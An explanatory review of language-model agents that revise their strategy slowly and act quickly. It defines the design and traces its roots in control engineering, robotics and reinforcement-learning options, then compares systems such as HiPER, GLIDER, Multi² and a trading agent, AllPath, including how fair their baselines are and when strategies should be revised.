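# LLM agents that revise strategy slowly and act quickly: design, stability and transparency

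## What it means to separate strategy from action

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model agent is a program in which the model receives a description of a situation and outputs an action, such as clicking a link, running a command or changing a price, which ordinary software then carries out. Some of these agents have a strategy layer, which reconsiders the general approach from time to time, and an executor, which chooses each action within the current approach.

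Designers who separate an agent's strategy from its actions expect steadier behaviour and a record that people can inspect, with the largest benefit where conditions keep changing. Nobody can assess those expectations if "separating strategy from action" describes any design with two components, so the term first needs a narrower definition.

### The loop and the flat agent

Every agent of this sort repeatedly receives an observation and takes an action, and the next observation reflects what the action did. In the notation of *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the agent receives an observation $o_t$ at step $t$ and takes an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives each available action a probability. The context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ contains everything the agent has seen and done so far. For a language model, the context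 is the text in the prompt.

ReAct extends this loop by letting the model write a "thought", a sentence or two of reasoning, instead of taking an action at any step. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation; it only adds to the context for later steps. When the model uses Wikipedia to answer questions, thoughts and actions strictly alternate. The model writes down what it needs to look up, searches, reads the first five sentences of the article, writes down what it has learned, and then searches again or answers.

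This is the usual example of a flat agent, which has a single decision level and reconsiders everything at every step. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a flat agent as one that uses no temporally extended actions, which are choices that govern more than one step.

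Flat agents can perform well. With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of task instances by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores) and by 10 on WebShop (a simulated shopping site). A typical fault was that the model sometimes repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and never left the loop. Reasoning errors, a category that includes these repetitions, made up 47% of the failures that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand on one question-answering dataset. The model was PaLM-540B, which is now several generations old, so the fault itself matters more here than how often it occurred.

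### The definition

Let $s_t$ be the state, meaning the agent's information about its situation at step $t$, and let $z_t$ be the strategy in force. At every step the executor draws an action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\text{low}}(a \mid s_t, z_t)$$

The strategy layer runs only at certain steps, called revision times, when it may change or replace the strategy $z$. At all other steps, $z_t = z_{t-1}$. The revision interval, $K$, is the number of steps (or the time) between consecutive revisions. The strategy can take any form, such as a subgoal, a plan, a file of rules, a program or a list of numbers.

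For example, suppose an online shop's agent sets prices every hour and rewrites its pricing policy every week, so one step is an hour and $K$ is 168. The state contains the stock, recent sales and rival shops' prices. This week's policy is to match the cheapest rival but never go below 15% above cost. A kettle costs the shop £20, so its minimum price is £23. While the cheapest rival charges £26, the executor charges £26 too. On Wednesday the rival cuts its price to £22, and an hour later the executor has lowered its own to the £23 minimum. The executor changed the price because the state had changed, while the policy stayed the same.

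The example also shows why persistence alone isn't enough for a separation. The executor must keep reading the state. An agent that writes out 168 prices on Sunday night and plays them back is following a script, and it would have stayed at £26 all week. The strategy must also affect the actions. If this week's policy had been to clear the kettles at any price, the same executor would have charged £22 in the same hour against the same rival. If no change to $z$ would alter the action in any state, $z$ is not a strategy under the definition.

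The shop's weekly rewrite is a scheduled revision. An agent can instead revise its strategy whenever a trigger occurs, which is an event or signal such as the warehouse running out of kettles or two days passing without a sale. Under triggers, $K$ varies from one revision to the next, and many designs combine a trigger with a maximum interval between revisions. If $K = 1$ throughout, the agent reconsiders its strategy before every action and is flat, even if its designers call it something else. An agent that plans once at the start and never revises still separates strategy from action if its executor responds to the state, but it can only adapt as far as its first plan allows.

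### Environments that change their rules

Much of the change the shop faces is ordinary, such as falling stock, the arrival of evening or a rival's new price. Reinforcement learning usually describes such a world as a Markov decision process, in which a fixed probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ governs the next state and a fixed function determines the reward. The state can change constantly while these rules stay the same. An environment is non-stationary when the rules, the rewards or the behaviour of other actors change while the agent is working, so that $p$ itself depends on time. If a price-comparison site starts to rank shops by delivery speed, a price of £23 no longer brings the sales it brought last month. If rivals install pricing agents of their own, a price cut that used to win customers may now start a price war.

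Where this line falls depends on what the agent can observe. If the shop's data included a field for whether each rival prices automatically, the arrival of the rivals' agents would be one more change of state, and a good enough executor could respond to it. Whether the world is non-stationary therefore depends partly on how the agent describes it. This matters for language models because their long contexts can contain enough history to infer that something has shifted, even when no field records it.

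Changing rules pose a particular problem for the separation. The pricing policy is based on assumptions about how customers and rivals respond, and the executor keeps applying those assumptions until the next revision. Staleness is the loss that results from following a strategy made for conditions that no longer hold. Klissarov and colleagues note that holding one behaviour over many steps reduces how often an agent must deliberate, but can hurt performance when conditions call for a different behaviour. A held strategy therefore does the most damage in the same setting for which designers most strongly recommend the separation. Whether the gain exceeds the damage is an empirical question.

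### What the separation is not

Strategy is separate from action only if it persists for more than one action. Giving models different roles does not ensure this, although people often confuse the two. An agent may use one model as "planner", another as "coder" and a third as "critic", but call all three before every action, so that every role runs at the same pace. If the planner issues a new instruction each time the coder acts, $K$ is 1 and no instruction persists from one action to the next.

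One model can also fill both levels if the program asks it for a strategy at some steps and for actions under that strategy at others. Klissarov and colleagues go further and argue that hierarchy lies in the algorithm, meaning how an agent defines and learns its behaviour, rather than in the architecture, so even a single undivided network may be hierarchical inside. That seems right for reinforcement learning, but it's less useful to someone who wants to inspect an agent, because an observer can't read a strategy that exists only implicitly in a network's parameters.

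Separating strategy from action also differs from reasoning at length before each action, though the two look similar. "Slow" can mean slow to compute or slow to change, and an agent can easily be one without the other. A shop agent that reasons for ten minutes before setting each hourly price, and starts from nothing each time, is a flat agent that computes slowly, because it doesn't commit to a strategy from one price to the next. A strategy layer could choose among five ready-made policies once a week and take only a millisecond to do it.

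Finally, some learning schemes use fast and slow weights. Weights are the numbers in a network that training adjusts. These schemes adjust one set quickly to absorb recent events and another gradually to retain what holds in general, so the two speeds are speeds of learning. In the formula above, the weights are part of $\pi_{\text{low}}$, while $z$ is an input to it. An agent can therefore separate strategy from action even if its weights never change, and having fast and slow weights does not guarantee that separation.

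### Hard cases

An agent that rewrites its to-do list from scratch at every step is flat by the definition, even if the list comes out the same forty times in a row. An observer who read only the lists could not distinguish it from an agent with a persistent strategy, but nothing in the agent holds the list in place. One odd observation can overturn the whole list at any step, and the agent reconsiders all of it each time whether or not anything changes. If the program instead lets the model edit the list only when it has ticked off an item, the list becomes a strategy, and ticking off an item becomes the trigger for revising it.

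A trading agent buys and sells all day, and every night a model reviews the day's trades. Whether this agent separates strategy from action depends on how the review is used, so the word "review" in a system description isn't enough to classify it. If the review rewrites the rules or the position limits that the agent loads in the morning, the agent is separated and $K$ is one trading day. If the review only goes to a manager's inbox, the agent is flat and the review is just a record. If the nightly job only adjusts the network's weights, it is training.

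A standing instruction from a person, such as "be cautious with customers' money", belongs to the task, because no part of the agent wrote it or can change it. An agent that has only such an instruction is flat, even though the instruction persists and may well affect every action.

ReAct is the most difficult case. On tasks with many actions, Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write a thought instead of making thoughts and actions alternate, and thoughts appear at only a few points. A thought that the agent should first find the pepper shaker and then put it in the drawer can stay in the context through several actions. This looks much like a strategy that the model revises when it chooses.

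The literature still classifies ReAct as a flat agent; Park and Kwon (2026), for instance, use it as the non-hierarchical baseline in *Multi²*. This is defensible because the same policy can think again or ignore what it wrote at every step. The thoughts also may not steer the actions as a strategy would. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the method's success to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt performance. This evidence is indirect, since the study measured task success and not whether a different thought would have produced a different action. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an agent is following a plan just because the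 plan is in its context.

### Three predecessors

The idea of two speeds is far older than language models, and three earlier fields each worked out a different part of it.

Process engineers call their version cascade control. In one example, an outer controller for temperature sets a target for steam flow, and an inner controller moves the valve to reach it. Franks and Worley (1956), in *Quantitative Analysis of Cascade Control*, simulated such pairs on an analog computer. They fixed the main delay of the inner part at ten seconds, tried seven values for the outer part and plotted all results against the ratio of the two, so that the same curves would apply to processes that take minutes or hours.

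Engineering courses now teach the ratio as a condition for using cascade control. According to NPTEL's *Cascade Control*, the method has little or no advantage unless the inner process is significantly faster than the outer one. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* requires it to be at least three times as fast, because a slow inner loop can make the pair unstable. "Faster" refers to how soon the process responds, not how often the controller computes. The shop's executor acts 168 times per revision, but if customers take ten days to react to a new price level, a weekly revision comes too soon to judge each policy by its effects.

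Research in robotics showed that whether an agent is fast or slow depends on how quickly its surroundings change. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) recounts how robots up to the mid-1980s built a model of their surroundings, computed a plan and then executed it. The world could change while the robot was still planning, and one unexpected outcome could leave it carrying out the rest of its plan in the wrong place. Rodney Brooks responded by building robots that did not plan. They were quick, but the approach proved hard to extend to complex tasks.

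Around 1990, at least three groups independently arrived at a compromise with three layers, which Gat traces to R. James Firby's 1989 thesis. A controller couples sensors to motors and stores almost no information about the past. A sequencer keeps track of the past and selects which of the controller's behaviours is active. A deliberator makes plans, and the robot may switch behaviour several times before a plan is ready. The two-level definition applies to each neighbouring pair of layers, so the sequencer is the strategy layer for the controller and the executor for the deliberator.

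The evidence for the compromise was practical. Gat's robot Alfred was the only entrant to complete the coffee-delivery event at a 1993 contest. One person had written its contest code in three days, and Gat himself calls its planner trivial. This is one robot, described by the inventor of its architecture, but several groups converged on the same structure, which is some further evidence.

Gat also notes that if the world changed slowly enough, or the planner were fast enough, the planner could run inside the controller. In 1998 he judged this impossible in realistic environments. It is possible in the shop, where a current language model could rethink the entire pricing policy well within each hour. When the planner is fast enough, the original reason for the separation no longer applies, and it has to be justified by cost, steadiness or legibility.

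The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a course of action with three components: an initiation set of states in which the agent may start the option, a policy that selects actions while it runs, and a termination condition $\beta(s)$, the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state $s$. A higher policy picks an option, the option's policy acts until termination, and the higher policy picks again. In the notation above, the option is $z$ and terminations are the revision times. Options can also time out, which gives a maximum $K$.

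The standard illustration of options is a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. When the goal is a doorway, an agent that plans with options for walking to doorways works out the value of every cell in two rounds of computation. After two rounds of planning with single moves, most cells still have their initial value of zero. If the goal is in the middle of a room, however, doorway options alone can never solve the task, so the agent also needs single moves.

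Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions as with options. Separating strategy from action therefore cannot raise the best achievable result in a fixed environment. Any gain claimed for language model agents in such an environment must come from making good behaviour easier to find, and a poor set of strategies puts the best behaviour out of reach.

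The other consequence is that some reluctance to switch strategies is part of what separates strategy from action, even though each decision not to switch may look like a mistake. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can improve on its plan by checking at every step whether switching to another option now has a higher value than continuing, and switching if so. But if the higher policy always picks the option with the highest value, an agent that also switches in this way will follow whichever option is best in the current state at each step (ties aside), exactly as if it chose afresh every time. Its current strategy then carries no information that the state does not, and it has become the agent with the to-do list.

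### A warning about names

None of this vocabulary is standard. Papers call the strategy layer a planner, a high-level policy, a manager or a slow system, and the executor a worker, a controller or a low-level policy. The strategy layer may pass the executor an option, a skill, a goal or a plan.

The labels most likely to mislead are "System 1" and "System 2", which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular. In his usage, as artint.info's *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* summarises it, System 1 is the fast, automatic lower level and System 2 is the slow, deliberate higher level. Most writers on agents who borrow the terms keep these meanings, but in Park and Kwon's Multi², System 1 writes the subgoals and System 2 takes the actions. A reader who assumes Kahneman's meaning will attribute the paper's findings to the wrong half of the agent.

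## How the two levels are built and connected

The definition leaves the designer to choose what form the strategy takes, what writes it, what decides that it should change, and which parts of the agent learn. Existing systems range from a single language model that does everything in one short reply to a model that edits a file of trading rules each night while ordinary code does the trading.

### One model for both levels

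Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, trained a single language model to handle both levels in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. At each turn the prompt gives the task, the most recent observations and actions, the current subgoal (the intermediate objective the agent is pursuing) and the currently available actions. The model replies with the word KEEP or SWITCH, a subgoal, and one of the available actions, in that order. It must copy the old subgoal word for word if it chose KEEP, or write a new one if it chose SWITCH. A new subgoal should normally take only a few actions to achieve.

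Let $q_t$ be 1 if the model writes SWITCH at turn $t$ and 0 if it writes KEEP. With $z_t$ for the subgoal, as before, the probability of a whole reply is

$$\pi(q_t, z_t, a_t \mid s_t, z_{t-1}) = \pi(q_t \mid s_t, z_{t-1})\,\big[(1-q_t)\,\mathbf{1}[z_t = z_{t-1}] + q_t\,\pi(z_t \mid s_t)\big]\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_t)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so after KEEP the middle factor allows only the old subgoal. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and conditions each token on the text before it. Putting the subgoal before the action therefore makes the action depend on the subgoal, so the agent doesn't need a second network as a planner.

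Peng and colleagues print an episode in which the agent must put a clean knife on a side table. By the third turn, its subgoal is "find a knife" and it has searched one dining table without success. It now sees a knife on another table, writes KEEP and picks the knife up. On the fourth turn it writes SWITCH, sets the subgoal "clean the knife 1" and walks to the sink. On the fifth it writes KEEP and cleans the knife. On the sixth it writes SWITCH again, sets a subgoal of putting the knife on the side table, and goes there. Both switches come directly after an observation that the previous subgoal is complete. The model learned to write subgoals from the final outcomes of its attempts, without labelled examples to imitate.

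Learning from outcomes alone is difficult because the game gives a reward of 10 for success and nothing along the way. If the agent fails after thirty turns, the cause could be a poor subgoal, a badly timed switch between subgoals or a single bad action. HiPER scores these decisions separately. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for every turn of delay. $V_{\text{high}}(s)$ is the predicted return in state $s$ when the model is about to choose a new subgoal, and $V_{\text{low}}(s, z)$ is the predicted return while it pursues subgoal $z$. Training then makes a decision more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it led to a higher return than the critic had predicted.

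For an action, the surplus at one turn is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{low}}(s_t, z_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward. $V_{\text{next}}$ is $V_{\text{low}}(s_{t+1}, z_t)$ if the subgoal stays in force and $V_{\text{high}}(s_{t+1})$ if the model switches at the next turn. The action's advantage adds up these surpluses, with shrinking weights, but only until the subgoal ends. When the agent picks up the knife on turn three, the action gets credit for reaching a state in which the agent holds a knife and can choose what to do next. Whatever happens at the sink affects this credit only through the critic's prediction.

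For a subgoal, the method treats the whole stretch of turns under it as a single step. If the subgoal starts at turn $b$ and the next one starts at turn $b'$, the surplus is

$$\delta_b = \sum_{t=b}^{b'-1} \gamma^{t-b} r_t + \gamma^{b'-b} V_{\text{high}}(s_{b'}) - V_{\text{high}}(s_b)$$

The subgoal's advantage also includes the surpluses of later subgoals, again with shrinking weights. The subgoal "clean the knife 1" covers turns four and five, so its advantage depends mainly on how much the agent's position improves from turn four to turn six.

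The decision to keep or switch has the advantage

$$A_t = (q_t - \beta_t)\,\big[V_{\text{high}}(s_t) - V_{\text{low}}(s_t, z_{t-1})\big]$$

where $\beta_t$ is the probability that the model switches. Suppose that on turn four the critic expects a return of 8 after a new subgoal and only 5 if the agent goes on looking for a knife, and that the model switches with probability 0.3. SWITCH then has an advantage of $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$, and KEEP would have had $-0.3 \times 3 = -0.9$.

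The bracketed term makes the same comparison as Sutton and colleagues' rule for abandoning an option early. If the model always chose the best available subgoal, this term would never be negative, and training would never favour KEEP. In practice, training can favour KEEP because a newly chosen subgoal can turn out worse than the current one. Peng and colleagues also subtract a small penalty for every KEEP to stop the model from holding one subgoal for an entire episode. The 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 76.6% of ALFWorld tasks without this penalty and between 90.9% and 95.3% with it, depending on the size of the penalty. Switching becomes more frequent early in training and then settles, and the trained agent still holds subgoals for several turns at a time.

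HiPER is close to being a flat agent, because its prompt has the model reconsider the subgoal at every step, and the subgoal persists only if the trained model copies it. The copy isn't always exact. At the end of another printed episode, the model writes KEEP but adds a "the" to the subgoal. HiPER still meets the definition because new subgoals appear only after SWITCH, and the model itself evaluates the trigger every turn.

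Using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HiPER completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. The strongest flat method, GiGPO, which compares the results of different actions from the same state, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. The gap was widest on chores that involve finding and placing two objects, where HiPER completed 95.5% and GiGPO 79.2%. HiPER also learned faster, passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps. Two common flat methods, PPO, which uses a critic, and GRPO, which scores each attempt against a group of others, needed about 140. Faster learning is what we would expect if separating the two levels makes good behaviour easier to find without raising the best achievable result.

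The gain on WebShop is harder to attribute to subgoals. In the one shopping episode that Peng and colleagues print, the first subgoal restates nearly the whole request (a bright aqua men's dress shirt, extra small, under $60), and the only later subgoal rearranges the same words. They acknowledge that the benefit of planning is less evident there and explain this by the shorter episodes.

Peng and colleagues also prove that HiPER's scores for actions are no noisier than flat ones. A flat score is $G - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s]$, the actual return $G$ minus the return predicted from the state. HiPER predicts from both the state and the subgoal, which can only improve the prediction, and it replaces the rewards after the subgoal ends with their expected value, which removes the randomness of later turns. But the proof assumes a perfect critic and a flat method that uses the full return. Flat methods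 with critics normally also replace part of the future with a prediction, so the difference in practice may be smaller.

### Two trained levels

HiPER can change its subgoal at any turn. GLIDER, the system presented in *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), calls its strategy layer only every $c$ steps, where $c$ may be larger for a harder sub-task. Between these calls, the executor receives the current observation and the sub-task. GLIDER uses one network for both levels but calls it separately for each, with a short prompt indicating whether to write a sub-task or an action.

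Each level has its own reward. The strategy layer gets the sum of the environment's rewards over the $c$ steps. The executor gets 1 when the observation shows that the sub-task is complete, for example that the agent is in the kitchen, and 0 otherwise. A failed attempt to boil water can therefore still teach the executor how to reach the kitchen.

Both levels are first trained to imitate recorded attempts. Training continues with offline reinforcement learning, which uses the same kind of recordings, without any new play, and makes the model favour the recorded decisions that a critic rates above average. The mix of recordings strongly affects performance. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments, the agent scored 29.7 out of 100 when it learned from expert attempts alone, 36.0 from mediocre attempts alone, and 68.3 from a mixture with two mediocre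 attempts for each expert one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the expert attempts are too alike to prepare the agent for unfamiliar situations.

That best score came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The strongest competitor, ETO, scored 52.3 with the same model. ETO is a single-level method that learns from pairs of better and worse attempts. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, GLIDER scored 75.4 and ETO scored 64.2.

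Hu and colleagues also claim that GLIDER adapts quickly to non-stationary environments. To test this, they left three ScienceWorld tasks out of training: testing conductivity, finding an animal and boiling a substance. They froze the executor and let only the strategy layer learn as the agent attempted each task. GLIDER scored higher at the start and improved faster than two standard learning algorithms. But the rules of these tasks don't change while the agent works on them, so the experiment is evidence that old skills transfer to new tasks and doesn't test adaptation to changing rules.

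Park and Kwon argue that long tasks often fail because small execution errors accumulate, and that a frozen executor can't correct them because it no longer learns. Their system, Multi², therefore gives each level its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the shared network stays fixed. The strategy layer learns by imitating expert subgoals and then stops learning. The executor first learns from recordings and then keeps improving through play. The program triggers a revision by requesting a new subgoal when the executor achieves the current one or the subgoal ends for another reason.

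During play, training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{A/\alpha} \log \pi_{\text{on}}(a \mid s, z)\big] + \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{on}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{off}})$$

where $A$ is the action's advantage. The first term makes the executor repeat its actions, and far more strongly the ones that went well; a small $\alpha$ sharpens that preference. The second measures how far the executor's action probabilities have moved from those it had before play began, and $\eta$ sets how much that distance costs. Without it, the results varied more and included more bad failures.

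With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Multi² scored 67.6 on familiar types of ScienceWorld task, while GLIDER scored 60.5 in Park and Kwon's own runs. On ALFWorld, Multi² completed 57.9% of tasks of familiar types and 56.4% of tasks of new types, while GLIDER completed 43.6% and 37.9%. GLIDER scored higher on new types of ScienceWorld task, by 34.4 to 30.7, but Multi² scored higher on these with the two other models that Park and Kwon tried, so the exception may not mean much.

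Their most informative experiment changed how each level learns. The worst results came from training the strategy layer by reinforcement learning and the executor by imitation, the reverse of their design. When both levels used reinforcement learning, typical scores were lower and varied widely. When both used imitation, typical scores remained good but failures were frequent.

This seems to conflict with GLIDER, where Hu and colleagues raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter model from 50.2 to 68.3 by adding reinforcement learning at both levels. The two findings are compatible if most of GLIDER's gain came from a better executor. They always added it to both levels at once, so their experiment can't show how much each level contributed.

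### A language model that picks among finished skills

In games, an agent may have to act many times per second, which is too fast for a large language model. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, used small networks to choose the actions and a language model only to choose which network was in control. In their game, two teams of two fight over a zone in an arena, and the first team to hold it for eight seconds in total wins. When a player dies, that player's team loses half its progress.

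Each of the four small networks performs one skill: moving to the zone, fighting, defending the zone from inside, or retreating to pick up health. Hösch and colleagues trained each network separately for 10 million steps, with its own rewards. For example, retreating earned 10 points for each health pack, and fighting earned 3 for each kill. The language model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, received no further training.

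A timer prompts Gemma about twice a second with a coarse description of the game, such as whether each player's health is high, medium or low. The prompt explains when to use each skill, and Gemma must reply immediately, without reasoning, with two numbers that select a skill for each player. The skills act 12.5 times a second, so each choice lasts for about six actions. The strategy is only a pair of labels, but people can read them, unlike the latent vectors that some robot controllers pass between levels.

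Over 1,000 matches, the combined system beat a flat policy by 67.0% to 19.2%, and the rest were draws. It lost by 46.4% to 51.5% against a behaviour tree, a hand-written set of rules with a fixed order of priority. Hösch and colleagues call that result statistically equivalent because the difference wasn't significant ($p = 0.103$), but that doesn't show that the two systems perform equally well. Nine of the fifteen people who played against all the systems picked the language model's team as the most human-like. That team won 25.6% of its matches against people, compared with 13.3% for the behaviour tree and 1.1% for the flat policy.

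The language model therefore had an advantage over the rules in variety and in play against people, but it didn't win more often in direct competition. Hösch and colleagues suspect that it sometimes switched skills too early, and that a switch could leave the new skill in a situation that its training hadn't covered. The language model also could only choose among four existing skills, not create new ones.

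### A file that ordinary code runs

An executor doesn't have to be a neural network. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working version of the agent that trades all day and reviews its trades at night. It has run since August 2026 on an account with simulated money and real market prices. Each strategy is a text file with a reason for holding a stock, a list of rules, a level of authorisation and a status. The example included with the software buys $8,000 of Nvidia shares if the account has none and the price is below $205, and sells everything if the price falls below $170.

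During market hours, plain code checks the rules against current prices every 15 to 60 minutes, without using a language model. When a rule's condition is met, the code notifies the operator, queues an order for approval or trades at once, depending on the authorisation. It also enforces limits on the size and number of orders.

After the market closes, a language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) receives a summary of the day's trades and the full text of every strategy file. It can look up more information but can't place orders. It then writes a report and may propose new versions of the files. Code accepts a proposal only if the file hasn't changed since the model read it, the version number goes up, and the edits change only the rules and the stated reason. The model therefore can't give itself more authority or switch off the monitoring of a stock. None of the agent's weights change,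 so everything it learns must be written in a file that people can read.

In the first revision, for example, the model found and corrected a units error. The rules for buying more Nvidia shares were meant to apply only while the holding was below 12% of the account, and the limit was written as "12". But the code measured holdings as fractions, where 12% is 0.12, so the condition was always true and the limit had no effect. Code runs the rules exactly as written, which prevents misreadings but also means it can't make up for mistakes in the rules. A language model acting as executor might have guessed what "12" meant.

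The status field caused a worse failure. The code monitors only strategies marked active, but all four live strategies were marked as drafts for several days. During that time, none of the orders meant to limit losses was in operation. Every screen showed the strategies as normal, but the operator eventually noticed the problem.

For the first two and a half weeks, a person had to approve each change that the nightly review proposed. The operator, who is also the paper's first author, approved four and rejected two. Both rejected changes would have made the agent buy more shares after a price rise, and the operator expected prices to come back down. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically if they passed the checks, and all 56 passed. They added 19 rules, 11 of which the operator removed after a median of eight days. The removals suggest that the operator kept supervising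 changes after they took effect, though, as Zhang points out, a removal doesn't prove that the rule was bad.

Over the same five weeks, the operator approved another 53 revisions that a chat agent had proposed. The operator therefore approved about half of all changes to the strategy, even in the period that Zhang calls autonomous.

Zhang reports no investment returns, judging seven and a half weeks too short to assess them, and does not compare AllPath with a flat agent. AllPath is therefore evidence that the design can run for weeks and of how it fails, but not that it trades well. HexMachina, an agent that plays the board game Settlers of Catan, has the same kind of design, and its strategy is a program.

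### Whether the flat agents had a fair chance

Outperforming a flat agent supports separating the two levels only if the flat agent had comparable training, information and computation. The comparisons below come closest to meeting this condition in these studies.

| Study and task | Model and training | With a strategy layer | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, ALFWorld, success | Qwen 1.5B, PPO | 81.3% | 68.2% |
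| | Qwen 1.5B, GiGPO | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| | Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 69.8% | 71.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, score | Llama 1B, imitation then offline learning | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| | Llama 3B, same stages | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| | Llama 8B, same stages | 68.3 | 53.9 |
| Hösch and colleagues, arena game, matches won | Gemma 27B with trained skills, against one trained policy | 67.0% | 19.2% |

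The best evidence is in the rows for ALFWorld, from an experiment Peng and colleagues ran to find out how much of HiPER's success came from its prompt. They trained agents with three existing algorithms on the KEEP or SWITCH format. An agent that replies in this format holds a subgoal from turn to turn, so by the definition it already separates strategy from action, although they count it as a baseline. Each row therefore compares a flat agent with a separated one that has the same model, algorithm, training length and limit of 512 tokens per reply. The separation helped clearly with PPO, somewhat with GiGPO and not at all with GRPO. The flat GiGPO figure comes from that method's own paper, so that comparison is a little less exact. Without any training, the new format lowered success from 8.3% to 2.9%.

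Even here, the prompts differ in more than the subgoal. The flat prompt requires step-by-step reasoning before each action, while the KEEP or SWITCH prompt doesn't allow it, so longer reasoning can't explain why the separated agents did better. But shorter replies may be easier for a small model to learn, with or without a subgoal. A flat prompt that asked only for an action would test this, but Peng and colleagues don't report one.

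HiPER reached 95.3% with the same small model, about four points more than GiGPO in the same format. Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to scoring the three decisions separately, but with three training runs per method, the ranges of the two results overlap. HiPER was also the only method with the penalty for KEEP, and without it HiPER scored 76.6%, below PPO's 81.3% in the same format. Since most turns are KEEPs, the penalty also discourages slow attempts. At 0.3 per turn, twenty KEEPs subtract 6 from the reward of 10 for success. A fairer test would have penalized slow attempts in the other methods too.

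Hu and colleagues trained their flat agent in the same stages as GLIDER, and GLIDER scored higher at every model size. The gap is about five points for the two smaller models and 14 for the largest. But the flat agent did worse with 8 billion parameters than with 3 billion, which suggests that something went wrong in its training at that size, so five points is probably the safer estimate. GLIDER also learned from recordings divided into sub-tasks, and a flat agent presumably can't use those labels.

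Park and Kwon compared Multi², their two-level agent, with a weak baseline. This flat agent, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, completed 7.5% of familiar ALFWorld tasks, while an untrained ReAct agent with the same model completed 6.7%. Peng and colleagues used GRPO to raise a model half that size from 8.3% to 71.1%. The two studies differ in their prompts and test conditions, but GRPO barely improved Park and Kwon's flat agent, so Multi²'s advantage over it is weak evidence for separating the levels. Their test of a single-level version of Multi² is more relevant. That version had clearly lower typical scores on ScienceWorld than the two-level version.

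The arena game is the least even comparison. The four skills were trained for 40 million steps in total, and the flat policy for 30 million. The language model had information about the whole game, while each flat player had information only about its own surroundings. The flat policy also earned 3 points for a kill and 10 for a win, so four kills earned more than winning. It became the best fighter, with two kills for every death, but lost most of its matches. The hand-written rules, which also had access to the whole game, beat the flat policy by even more than the language model did. The wider view and the division into four behaviours may therefore explain most of the advantage over the flat policy.

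None of these studies compares its system with a flat agent on a frontier model (one of the most capable models available). Only AllPath uses such a model, and it has no flat version for comparison. The results from small models don't show clearly how the benefit changes with scale. HiPER's lead over flat GiGPO on ALFWorld shrank from 8.6 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 6.6 with 7 billion, but there was also less room for improvement with the larger model. The models in these comparisons are small enough to lose track of household tasks. A stronger model may stay on task without a separate strategy, in which case much of the measured gain would disappear.

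## When the strategy should be revised

A shop that rarely rewrites its pricing policy ends up with an outdated one. If it rewrites the policy constantly, it spends resources on every rewrite and never keeps a policy long enough to find out whether it works. Of the systems described so far, GLIDER revises on a fixed schedule, Multi² revises when triggered, and HiPER's model learns when to switch.

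A schedule is easy to build and to predict, but it does not respond to what happens between revisions. A trigger responds to events, though only the kinds its designer anticipated. A learned decision can draw on anything in the agent's context, but the agent has to discover good timing from sparse rewards, and training can push it towards revising at every step or not at all.

### A simple model of the interval

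The model in this subsection is an illustration, not a finding from any study. Suppose that each revision costs $c$, in the same units as the task's reward, and produces a strategy that fits current conditions perfectly. The fit then worsens steadily, so that the strategy loses nothing in its first step, $d$ in the next, $2d$ in the one after that, and so on. If the agent revises every $K$ steps, staleness costs it the following amount over one interval:

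$$0 + d + 2d + \cdots + (K-1)d = \frac{dK(K-1)}{2}$$

Adding the cost of one revision and dividing by $K$ gives the mean loss per step:

$$L(K) = \frac{c}{K} + \frac{d(K-1)}{2}$$

A longer interval reduces the loss per step from revising but increases the loss from staleness. The slope of $L$ is $-c/K^2 + d/2$, which is zero at $K = \sqrt{2c/d}$, so the loss is lowest near that interval. With $c = 9$ and $d = 0.5$, the best interval is 6 steps.

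| Revision interval $K$ | Cost of revising, per step | Staleness, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 24 | 0.38 | 5.75 | 6.13 |

Any interval from 4 to 9 steps comes within about 10% of the minimum, so a designer doesn't need precise values of $c$ and $d$. Because of the square root, a cheaper model that cuts the cost of a revision to a quarter only halves the best interval. If $c$ is no larger than $d$, no interval beats $K = 1$, which is the flat agent. Gat described this situation, in which a planner is fast enough to run inside the controller.

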